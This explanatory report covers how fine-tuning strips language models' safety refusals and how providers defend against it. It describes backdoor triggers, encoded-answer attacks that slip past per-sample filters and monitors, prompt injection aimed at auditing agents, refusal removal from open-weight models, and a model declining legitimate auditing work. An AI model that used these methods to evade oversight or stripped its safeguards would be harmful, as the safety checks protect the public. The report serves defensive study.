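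That would explain how ten examples could weaken the safeguards even though Microsoft advises its customers that ten are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses. Ten examples are probably too few to teach a model a new skill, such as sorting insurance claims. But GPT-3.5 Turbo already had whatever knowledge it used to answer the harmful requests, so the training only had to change whether it answered.

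Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that contained nothing overtly harmful also raised its harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%, so companies can't rely only on screening the uploaded data.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is an older model, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for its last general versions and fine-tuned copies. OpenAI and other companies have added protections since 2023, and Anthropic stated in 2024 that its fine-tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 models' low risk of harmful outputs. However, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tunable models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could still be made to comply fully with harmful requests.

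### Where the habit breaks

One explanation for why so little training is enough is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), who found this, also tracked how training on harmful examples changed the open-weight model Llama 2 at each position in its answers. The largest changes came in the opening words.

This happens because the loss for an answer is the sum of the losses for each word or word fragment in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety-trained model gives a cooperative opening word a probability of 0.1% and a typical later word 50%. The opening word adds −ln(0.001), or about 6.9, to the loss, while the later word adds about 0.7. By this measure, training pushes about ten times as hard on the opening word, where the refusal would have been.

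In the experiment, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test requests before fine-tuning. The rate rose to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked at the layers of the network instead of the positions in the answer, and used only harmless training examples. At each layer, they measured how strongly the model leaned towards refusing a harmful request:

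*margin = (score of the likeliest refusal word) − (score of the likeliest compliance word)*

Before fine-tuning, the refusal score exceeded the compliance score in the late layers, so the model refused. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the refusal score rose through the network almost as it had before, but the compliance score rose earlier and further, and the refusal score never exceeded it. When the researchers copied internal activity from one version of the model into the other, the final layer had the most influence on whether the model refused.

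On this account, the fine-tuned model still encodes that the request should be refused, but that information no longer determines the answer. Two other results support this. A small number of refusal examples restored refusals, which would be surprising if the model had to learn from scratch what counts as harmful. Starting the answers with a fixed refusal-style phrase also halved the rate of harmful answers, without any change to the weights.

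Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive the model's outputs were to small changes in its weights. In one part of the last layer, fine-tuning made refusals 11.2 times as sensitive as before, but answers to science questions only 1.2 times as sensitive. Consistent with this, the share of harmful requests the models answered rose from nearly zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on the science questions fell by only about 10%. A customer who checked only whether the tuned model still performed its intended task well would see little sign of the weakened safeguards.

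The two explanations are compatible, since both place the damage near the point where the model commits to an answer. It is less certain how well they apply to the newest closed models, because researchers need the weights for this kind of analysis, and Guo and colleagues studied models trained to refuse with two fairly simple methods. A model that reasons about a written policy before it answers may lose its refusals differently, or more slowly.

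### Erosion by accident

In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning on harmless datasets weakened safeguards less than fine-tuning on harmful examples, but it showed that developers can weaken safeguards without intending to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor high-school students. The company trusts the original model's safety too much and doesn't take proper precautions, so the students may get a chatbot that produces harmful content unrelated to its educational purpose.

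Later studies have found the same effect with quite different data. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially weakened the refusals of two open-weight models, though less than harmful data did. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also found that purely harmless examples could compromise refusals. They call any significant departure from a model's original safety policy "safety alignment drift", which includes cases where a fine-tuned model starts to refuse harmless requests.

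The effect varies widely. In 2023, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 12% to 19% of the time after one pass through a harmless dataset, far below the 85.7% that Guo and colleagues reached in their worst case. The models and training methods differed, and the 2023 team found that larger adjustments at each training step generally weakened safeguards more. Because of this variation, customers can only know how much fine-tuning has weakened a model's safeguards by testing the finished model on harmful requests.

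Removing a few bad examples from the fine-tuning data probably won't do much to preserve a model's safeguards. Some researchers had suggested that the damage came from a small number of unusual examples whose effect on the weights conflicted with the earlier safety training. Guo and colleagues trained on the examples that conflicted most, those that conflicted least, and a random selection, and refusals collapsed to a similar degree in all three cases.

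Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards unevenly. In the 2023 tests, safeguards against requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than those for other categories, in both models and with every harmless dataset. Someone who checked the tuned model with a few questions about weapons might conclude that it still refused harmful requests.

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also affect a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model tuned on one image dataset was asked an ordinary question about a picture and described a skydiving scene that wasn't there. An automated judge gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. After further training on harmless examples, the model gave a judgmental, stereotyped answer that scored 55. This is a single example, but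 it suggests that a company can't predict from the subject of the uploaded data which safeguards to retest, and that further training on harmless examples may not fully repair the damage.

Accidental and deliberate cases need different responses. An honest customer would probably welcome a warning that its model had become unsafe, or an automatic repair, while an attacker would try to get around both. The company can't always tell from the uploaded data which kind of customer it has. Qi, Zeng and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows harmless data can erode refusals might choose harmless data on purpose.

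### Fine-tuning compared with jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak prompt works only in the conversation that contains it, so the attacker has to include it each time, and the company may have blocked it. Once fine-tuning has removed a model's refusals, the attacker can make harmful requests directly in any number of conversations. This also makes long tasks easier, because the attacker doesn't have to keep disguising the request over dozens of exchanges.

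A private fine-tuned copy also doesn't receive the company's later improvements to the original model. If the company learns of a new jailbreak and trains its next version to resist it, that training protects only users of the new version. OpenAI keeps fine-tuned models available until it retires the base model, so a copy with weakened refusals could stay in use for years unless somebody checks it.

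Jailbreak prompts spread more easily than tuned models, however, because anyone can copy one from a forum and try it from a new account. A tuned model is available only through the account that made it, unless the customer resells access, and the company can switch it off without affecting anyone else.

Customers who fine-tune a model also leave better evidence. OpenAI's record of a training job includes the customer's organisation, the uploaded file and the resulting model. Deploying a tuned model on Microsoft's service requires a cloud subscription and an account with the right permissions. An investigator who finds a model misbehaving can therefore trace it to a customer and read its training examples. Stolen accounts and false identities weaken this protection, as they do for ordinary use, but the attacker still has to upload the training data before getting a tuned model.

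Screening outside the model helps against both jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and it matters more once the refusals are gone. An output classifier checks the answer's text, so it can block a dangerous answer from a tuned model as well as from the original, provided the company runs its classifiers on private copies. In the earlier illustration with GPT-5.6 Sol, about 8% of hostile cybersecurity prompts would get past both the model's refusals and the monitors. If fine-tuning removed the refusals entirely, the monitors would have to work alone, and the full 19.4% that they miss would get through, more than twice as many.

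Activation classifiers are a harder case, because fine-tuning changes some of the internal numbers they read. Guo and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging. If a tuned model still represents harmful requests differently from harmless ones, a classifier that reads its middle layers might still detect them, though a company would have to test this on its own tuned copies.

The classifiers cover only a few subjects. For others, such as fraud, the model's own refusals are the main protection during a conversation. Fine-tuning can remove those refusals, leaving only the later review of accounts.

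Stanford HAI's brief uses the 2023 results to argue that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, and that policymakers should pay less attention to the distinction. This is fair for the model's own refusals, which a customer could remove from GPT-3.5 Turbo about as cheaply as from Llama 2. But it is too strong for the whole system today, because a company that hosts a tuned model can still screen its answers, read the training file and close the account. A company can't do any of this once someone has downloaded the weights and retrained them.

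## Protecting a fine-tuning service

A company that hosts its customers' fine-tuned models has several chances to catch a dangerous one. It can check the customer, screen the uploaded examples, add its own safety examples, test the finished model, and monitor how people use it.

### Checking the customer

Before training starts, a company can check who the customer is, how they pay and how they have used its models so far. Vetting makes a failed attack a bigger setback, because the attacker loses an account that took some effort to get. Companies can also limit what each person in an account can do. Microsoft lets ordinary members of a customer's project train a model but allows only owners to deploy it, so someone who steals one login may not be able to use the model they train.

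Vetting does nothing about customers who mean no harm but weaken the model's refusals by accident.

### Screening the uploaded data

According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o and GPT-4, the company scans a customer's examples before training for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails. The customer learns which categories caused the failure and pays nothing. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have negotiated looser content filters elsewhere.

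Screening the training data stops people who upload openly harmful examples, like those in the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it does much less against an attacker who expects it. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reproduced eight published attacks whose examples look harmless one at a time, and ran the datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool. The tool flagged nothing in most of the datasets. It flagged the most in two that the researchers had adapted from a harmless public collection. The tool flags about 11% of the examples in that collection, including a reflection on why people fear death. In one of the two adapted datasets, 1% of the examples were there to corrupt the model, and the tool flagged none of those.

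A filter can reject honest data and still let an attack through. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked* on OpenAI's user forum, a customer says the company rejected a policy-compliant file as unsafe, and that many others had the same problem and got no explanation. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that account. A full explanation would help honest customers fix their files, but it would also help attackers write files that pass.

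### Adding safety examples

A customer's examples usually contain nothing that rewards refusing, so a company can mix in some in which the model declines harmful requests. If *s* is the share of safety examples in the mixture, training then minimises

*loss = (1 − s) × (average loss on the customer's examples) + s × (average loss on the safety examples)*

When a company mixes safety examples into a customer's fine-tuning data, their share of the data matters more than their number. If the company always added 100 safety examples, they would make up half of the training data for a customer with 100 examples but only 1% for a customer with 9,900.

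A company can mix safety examples into every fine-tuning job, so it doesn't need to spot bad customers. That makes mixing a good remedy for accidental damage, and Guo and colleagues' finding that a few refusal examples restored a tuned model's refusals suggests that it may take little extra data. Mixing is less effective against a deliberate attacker, because the added examples teach the model to refuse requests that resemble them, and an attacker can train it to respond to requests in a form they don't cover. Too many safety examples may also make the model refuse harmless requests and become useless for the customer's task.

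OpenAI leaves at least part of this work to the customer. When a tuned model fails its safety test, the company refers the customer to its published rules for model behaviour for guidance on what training data to add. Attackers have no reason to follow that advice, though honest customers probably will.

A company can also remove suspicious training examples, or steer the model away from unwanted concepts while it trains. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from before, during and after training, and found that a defence built for one stage rarely stopped attacks from the others. The results also varied with the model, so a company should test any such defence on the models it sells. A result from a small open-weight model may not carry over.

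### Testing the tuned model

Once training ends, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including hate, advice on illegal acts, self-harm instructions and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft runs simulated conversations with the tuned model to look for the same four kinds of content as in its data check. It doesn't charge for a model it rejects.

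These tests measure the model's behaviour directly, so they can catch damage from data that looked harmless. For a model near the limit, though, the result can come down to luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a category has 100 test questions and the company allows five bad answers. A model that answers badly 4% of the time would fail about one test in five. Chance may partly explain a case in the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, where a customer retrained on an old dataset with the same settings and saw the result go from pass to fail. A reply in the thread mentions an update to stop this from happening again, which suggests that OpenAI also had a problem on its side.

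A bigger weakness is that a test only reveals behaviour that its questions bring out. An attacker can train a model to behave normally unless a request contains a secret trigger or is written in a secret code. When Egler and colleagues put a standard set of 330 harmful requests to their attack models, the models looked relatively safe. The danger showed only when the researchers adapted the requests to each attack. In one example, the rate of harmful answers was 4% on the standard requests and 57% on the adapted ones.

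### Monitoring the model in use

An attacker who trains a model to misbehave on a trigger has to send that trigger to use it, so the company has another chance to catch the attack when requests arrive. Its output classifiers work on fine-tuned models too, but they miss answers written in a code they can't decode.

The company can also limit how long unused models stay available. Microsoft deletes a tuned model's deployment after 15 days without use, which leaves fewer forgotten copies running. The customer keeps the tuned model and can deploy it again.

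### The limit of judging samples one at a time

Data filters and output classifiers usually judge each sample separately. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, a 2025 paper by Davies, Winsor and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, showed that this approach has a limit that better filters can't remove.

They start from the fact that a harmless question usually has many acceptable answers, which differ in wording or grammar. If the choice between them follows a rule, the choice can carry information, and a model can learn the rule from examples. A filter that checks one example at a time finds only ordinary questions with ordinary answers, because the harm depends on a pattern across many examples.

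Making the filter stricter doesn't solve this. The researchers used only harmless samples that an attacker could collect from the original model before fine-tuning, so the text isn't unusual for that model. A filter that rejected these samples would also reject them from honest customers. Monitoring after release has the same problem, because the tuned model's answers look as ordinary as its training data.

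Davies and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Their tuned models answered harmful multiple-choice questions, and the attack got past a monitoring system the researchers had built, which caught other fine-tuning attacks.

The result is a strong reason not to rely on filters alone, but its practical danger is less clear. Picking one of four options conveys only two bits. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so a 300-word set of instructions would take around 900 answers. An attacker who already has a list of options and doesn't know which is right could learn a lot from a few answers, while someone who needs a full explanation would get it slowly. A scheme that packed more into each answer would be faster, but it would also distort the model's choices more, and a company that looked at many samples together might notice.

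### Judging the dataset as a whole

A company can learn more from the whole set than from single examples. Suppose a feature, such as a turn of phrase, appears in 1% of normal samples but in 5% of the 500 examples a customer uploads.

For any single example the feature is weak evidence. One honest example in a hundred has it, so a rule that rejected every example with the feature would throw out good data and still leave 95% of the suspect set untouched. Over the whole set, though, the company would expect 5 cases and finds 25. The standard deviation of the count is

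√(500 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 2.2

so the excess of 20 is about nine standard deviations. By chance, a set of 500 normal samples would contain 25 or more cases only about once in ten billion. The company usually won't know in advance which feature to look for, but the margin is large enough to allow for that. If it checked 10,000 features in each of 1,000 normal datasets, it would expect about 0.001 false alarms at this level.

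An attacker can respond by making the signal fainter. If the feature appeared in 2% of the 500 examples, the company would find 10 cases instead of the 5 expected by chance. That difference is only about 2.2 standard deviations, too small to stand out among thousands of checks. But the number of standard deviations grows with the square root of the number of examples, so with 8,000 examples the same 2% would stand out by nine. The attacker therefore has to keep the signal faint or the dataset small, and either probably makes it harder to teach the model anything.

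Statistical screening is difficult because honest datasets also differ from normal text. An insurer's examples will mention policyholders far more often than most text does, and a company that wants a consistent tone will repeat the same phrases on purpose. A test can show that a dataset is unusual, but nearly every dataset worth paying to train on is unusual, so someone still has to work out the purpose of the pattern.

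### AI agents that audit a training job

Egler and colleagues gave that job to an AI agent. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, with no special training. It received the customer's dataset, the tuned model and the original model, and it could use several tools in any order:

- It could read individual training examples.
- It could ask for a summary of the whole dataset, which a smaller model produced in chunks of 100 examples.
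- It could send the same request to both models and compare the answers.
- It could run the 330 harmful requests, either in standard form or adapted to an attack it suspected.
- It could write and run short programs, for example to decode an answer.

At the end, the agent gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explained the score. Comparing the two models separates what the customer's training changed from what the original model already did.

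The researchers tested the agent on the eight attacks and on five harmless jobs, run through OpenAI's service on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They audited each job 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of attack audits that the agent flagged, depending on how many false alarms the company would accept.

| Tools available to the agent | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
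|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, both models and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The main result is a 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. Detection rose sharply when the agent could adapt the standard requests to the training data, because it could read about a suspected trigger in the data and then try it on the model. The lower figures for the standard requests alone give an idea of how much a company misses if it only runs a fixed test after training.

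The 1% false-positive rate is a single false alarm, because the five harmless jobs gave only 100 audits for each set of tools. With all the tools, the agent's detection rate fell from 56.2% to 6.2% if the researchers allowed no false alarms. A different set of harmless jobs could easily have changed the 56.2% figure by a large amount.

Detection improved when the researchers ran ten audits of a job and gave the results to another agent, which read them, investigated further and set the final score. Using only the training data and the two models, this arrangement caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. A single audit with those tools took about 24 steps and several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. Ten or eleven audits would add roughly a tenth to the cost of training, which seems affordable.

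### What the auditor missed

With all its tools, the agent caught every attack at least some of the time, but its success varied a lot. It did worst on a model that had picked up bad behaviour from training only on sequences of numbers produced by a misbehaving model. No reader could find the harm in that data, but the attack is less likely, because the attacker may first need a misbehaving copy of the same kind of model.

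The agent also had trouble with a code that looks like ordinary English, because it had to keep track of the order of words over a long text. But it could learn a simpler letter-for-letter code from a few training examples, write a harmful request in it, and decode the model's answer. The researchers consider this their most promising result, since both filters and standard safety tests miss coded attacks.

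Reading a few examples often wasn't enough to detect an attack when the attacker had hidden the harmful part. In one dataset, 10 of 1,000 examples were adversarial, so an agent that read 20 at random would miss all of them about 82% of the time. A summary of the whole dataset let the agent find this attack.

Some of the false alarms were partly justified. Training GPT-4.1 to work in Kashmiri left it occasionally willing to answer harmful requests, though its answers weren't very coherent or useful. The agent also worried about a dataset of insecure code written for teaching, and it rated a job on proteins and disease as risky because it mistook the data for false medical information. A company should separate the question of whether a model has become less safe from whether the customer did anything wrong. If the model is less safe but the customer did nothing wrong, the sensible response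 is to repair the model, for instance with safety examples, and leave the account alone. A persistent auditor can also jailbreak a normal model and then blame the training for a weakness that was already there.

False alarms matter less here than for classifiers that screen every message, because a fine-tuning service handles far fewer cases. Suppose a company runs 100,000 training jobs and 100 are malicious. At the reported rates, the auditor would flag 56 of the malicious jobs and about 1,000 legitimate ones. Only about one flag in nineteen would be correct, but a small team could review them all.

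The misses are more worrying because the average detection rate of 56.2% combines attacks that the agent nearly always caught with ones it rarely caught, and an attacker would choose from the second group. Egler and colleagues say that attackers could still often evade their detector. Their eight attacks also didn't include the one by Davies and colleagues, so the study doesn't show whether an auditor can find a pattern spread across ordinary answers.

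An attacker who knows about the auditing agent can also try to manipulate it. The agent reads the customer's data, so the attacker could use prompt injection, adding text to the dataset that tells the agent everything is fine. The researchers tried to distract their agent and failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

Stronger models than Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025, should make better auditors. The choice of auditor made a difference in the researchers' tests. Given only the training data and the customer's model before and after fine-tuning, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, and Sonnet 4 caught 20.3%. The researchers couldn't use Anthropic's more capable Opus 4, because its safeguards made it refuse to work with coded text or material on chemical and biological weapons. A company that audits its customers' models would need an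 auditor with those safeguards loosened, much as security professionals need models with looser safeguards for their work.

### Who still sells fine-tuning

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never used the platform have been unable to start training jobs since May 7, 2026. On July 2, the company extended this restriction to organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

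OpenAI hasn't presented the closure of self-serve fine-tuning as a safety measure, and its notice gives no reason. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email to developers in which the company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that fewer uses need fine-tuning. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Safety may have played some part in private, but no public statement shows it. The closure still reduces the risk, because a stranger can no longer open an OpenAI account and train a model the same day.

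Other companies still sell fine-tuning for closed models, mostly older ones.

| Seller | Closed models customers can tune | Who can start a job |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and smaller versions of the first two; GPT-5 | Cloud customers; GPT-5 only with Microsoft's approval |
| Google | Gemini models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash | Cloud customers |
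| Amazon | Claude; the service began with Claude 3 Haiku in 2024 | Cloud customers |

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models but has gone in the opposite direction from OpenAI on fine-tuning. In February, davevoutila (2026) announced on Microsoft's blog, in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, that current customers could keep training those two models, and said that hundreds of customers were using tuned versions. In May, Microsoft moved GPT-5 tuning from a private trial to a full release that still requires approval. OpenAI plans to retire the same version of GPT-5 from its own API on December 11.

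Customers fine-tune GPT-5 by reinforcement, supplying a grader that scores answers instead of sample answers. A data filter could then have less to inspect, since the harmful instruction may be in the grader. A company that offers this method needs to review the grader as well as the training examples.

Microsoft also tunes four models that it describes as open-source, including Mistral's Ministral 3B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Its checks on these protect honest customers from accidents but do little to stop an attacker, who can download an open-weight model and train it elsewhere without them.

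Many of OpenAI's tuned models will remain available after its fine-tuning service closes, since as of late July the company had set no retirement date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini. After January 6 it will have no new training data to screen and no new tuned models to test, so it will have to rely on monitoring to catch any attack that has already passed those checks.

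## Why open-weight models have fewer safeguards

Microsoft can reject a customer's fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o because the copy stays on Microsoft's servers. It can't do this when somebody downloads an open-weight model and trains it on their own computer. Most other protections around a closed model also depend on the company hosting the model.

### What survives the download

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. The developer can no longer detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards as people find weaknesses, control who has access, or withdraw the model. The loss is permanent, because anyone can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private machines.

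| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model run by a hosting company | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and account checks | Yes | If the host wants them | No |
| Screening of requests and answers | Yes | If the host adds it | Only if the user adds it |
| Review of past conversations | Yes | If the host keeps them | No |
| Fix for a new jailbreak | Reaches everyone at once | If the host installs it | If the user installs it |
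| Withdrawal | Yes | From that host only | No |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, unless someone has altered the weights | Until the user removes them |

Refusals are also weaker without the account layer. When the institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, it occasionally refused a cybersecurity task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A closed service might ban a user after repeated blocked attempts, but nobody tracks those attempts when the model runs on a private machine.

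A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights. A shop that builds a customer assistant on an open-weight model has good reason to run the classifier, and the shop's customers can't switch it off.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a fixed version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it. The developer of a closed model can apply a fix for everyone at once. For example, Anthropic's new classifier covered every user of Claude Fable 5 as soon as the model returned in July 2026.

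The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse certain requests. Cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told CBS News that an open-weight model's safeguards are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. That is true for users who want to remove them, but someone who runs the model as published still gets refusals, and how well those work depends on the developer.

### When a hosting company runs the model

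Many people who use open-weight models never download one. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup needs at least 64 specialised chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, describes it as open but says most people who hold it can't run it. Users therefore pay Moonshot or another company to run it for them. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most heavily used models in August had open weights.

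A company that hosts an open-weight model can use nearly all the safeguards that OpenAI or Anthropic uses. But several companies can host the same weights, so a user blocked by one can look for another with looser rules. Against a determined attacker, the protection is therefore about as strong as that of the least careful host.

The size of the largest models also gives some protection, since few people can run them privately, but some capable models are much smaller. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), is among the best open-weight models at hacking. According to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it has 320 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). At one byte each, that is about 320 gigabytes, a fifth of the size of Kimi K3. A criminal group with some money could rent hardware to run it.

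Hosting also complicates safety tests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It warned that results might differ for people who use Z.ai's API, especially on safeguards. It tested the American closed models with their classifiers on, as the public gets them. The comparison therefore shows what people face when they run GLM-5.2 themselves or use the closed models, but not how much of the difference comes from better refusal training.

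### What developers choose not to do

Developers can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. They can still train it to refuse harmful requests, test it before release, publish the results, let outsiders examine it, or decide not to release it. Developers have varied a lot in which of these steps they took for recent releases.

The clearest evidence that openness isn't the whole explanation is CAISI's 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that, given public jailbreak prompts, DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with things like phishing and malware in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models. The American models included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI publishes, so an open-weight model can be hard to jailbreak if its developer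 works on its safeguards. In Just Security in August 2026, a critic of Chinese AI developers called their safeguards consistently weak and noted that one DeepSeek model had complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did better than that. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even with a public jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits without any mention of bad intent, it never refused, although each task could run to 300 turns. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity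 or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. The two cybersecurity findings are consistent if the model mostly recognises harmful intent that the user states outright, which serious attackers have no need to do.

Z.ai published no safeguard tests of its own for GLM-5.2, but it was more careful with GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, and used that time to test and strengthen its controls. Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and brought in vetted security partners.

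The controls were still weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. None of those techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the security research firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was set, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Two weeks may be too short to train a model to refuse well, and anyone could have removed the refusals afterwards.

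Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 left a similar gap. The model became available through Moonshot's own service on July 16, with the weights due by July 27, and the British and American institutes tested it in between. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. On a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. With those safeguards on, ordinary customers would get far less help from the American models, whereas ordinary users of Kimi K3 get its full ability.

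The period between a model's launch and the release of its weights is the last chance to act on such a finding. Moonshot did publish the weights, along with a technical report and a custom licence, according to TechInformed. A licence can stop a reputable business from reselling a model, but criminals will ignore it.

Meta and Google also test their open-weight models before release. According to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times investigation reprinted in The Irish Times, Meta's policy is not to release a version that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk. Withholding a model is the most valuable choice a developer has, since nobody can misuse weights that stay private. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss safer by removing harmful material from its training data, one of several attempts to build protection that lasts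 after release.

We know much less from published government tests about newer Western releases, such as Amazon's Ergo, than about Chinese models. CAISI's five reports on Chinese models since January 2025 follow from the US government's AI Action Plan, which requires tests of frontier AI from China. We therefore can't conclude from weak safeguards in GLM or Kimi that open-weight developers in general are careless.

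### How common altered versions are

Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that removing a model's refusals once took a senior employee at a leading lab, but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. The Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without special hardware. The altered model then answered questions about ricin doses that the original had refused to answer.

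Most people don't need to do that themselves, because they can download a model that somebody else has altered. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face that had been altered with one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. By the autumn, CBS News had found more than 8,000 under a single search term. The developer of one popular tool for altering models told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total.

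These numbers measure the supply of altered models better than the danger they pose. One original model can have dozens of altered copies in different sizes, many of them too weak to help with anything serious. The figure of 13 million downloads comes from the developer, and the same person may download a model many times. But none of the counts include models that people alter privately and never upload.

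What people do with the altered models is mostly unknown, because the models run offline and send no usage data to anyone. NPR found accounts on X that used them to make pornography, a user on a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with one. The police might use them to simulate attacks, and security researchers use them too. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries less about the information than about the tone, because some altered models respond to a bomb plan with cheerful encouragement. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned, warns that once weights are public it can be hard to tell legitimate uses from malicious ones. It suggests that sites like Hugging Face could limit access to models trained specifically for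 harm.

Good refusal training in an open-weight model is less useful when people can get altered versions that don't refuse, but it still has some value. A teenager using a homework app built on gpt-oss gets OpenAI's refusals, because the app's developer doesn't want to remove them. The training doesn't stop someone who searches for a model that never refuses.

### How far behind open-weight models are

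The value of closed safeguards depends a lot on how far downloadable models trail closed ones, and researchers measure that gap in several ways.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a fixed version of a general benchmark index and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. The open-weight model's lag is the number of days since then. The research group Epoch AI also estimates the lag in *Open-weight models*, and its researcher Barry estimates it for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

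| Estimate | Ability measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

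Raschka's number depends on when the gap is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it came out in November, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

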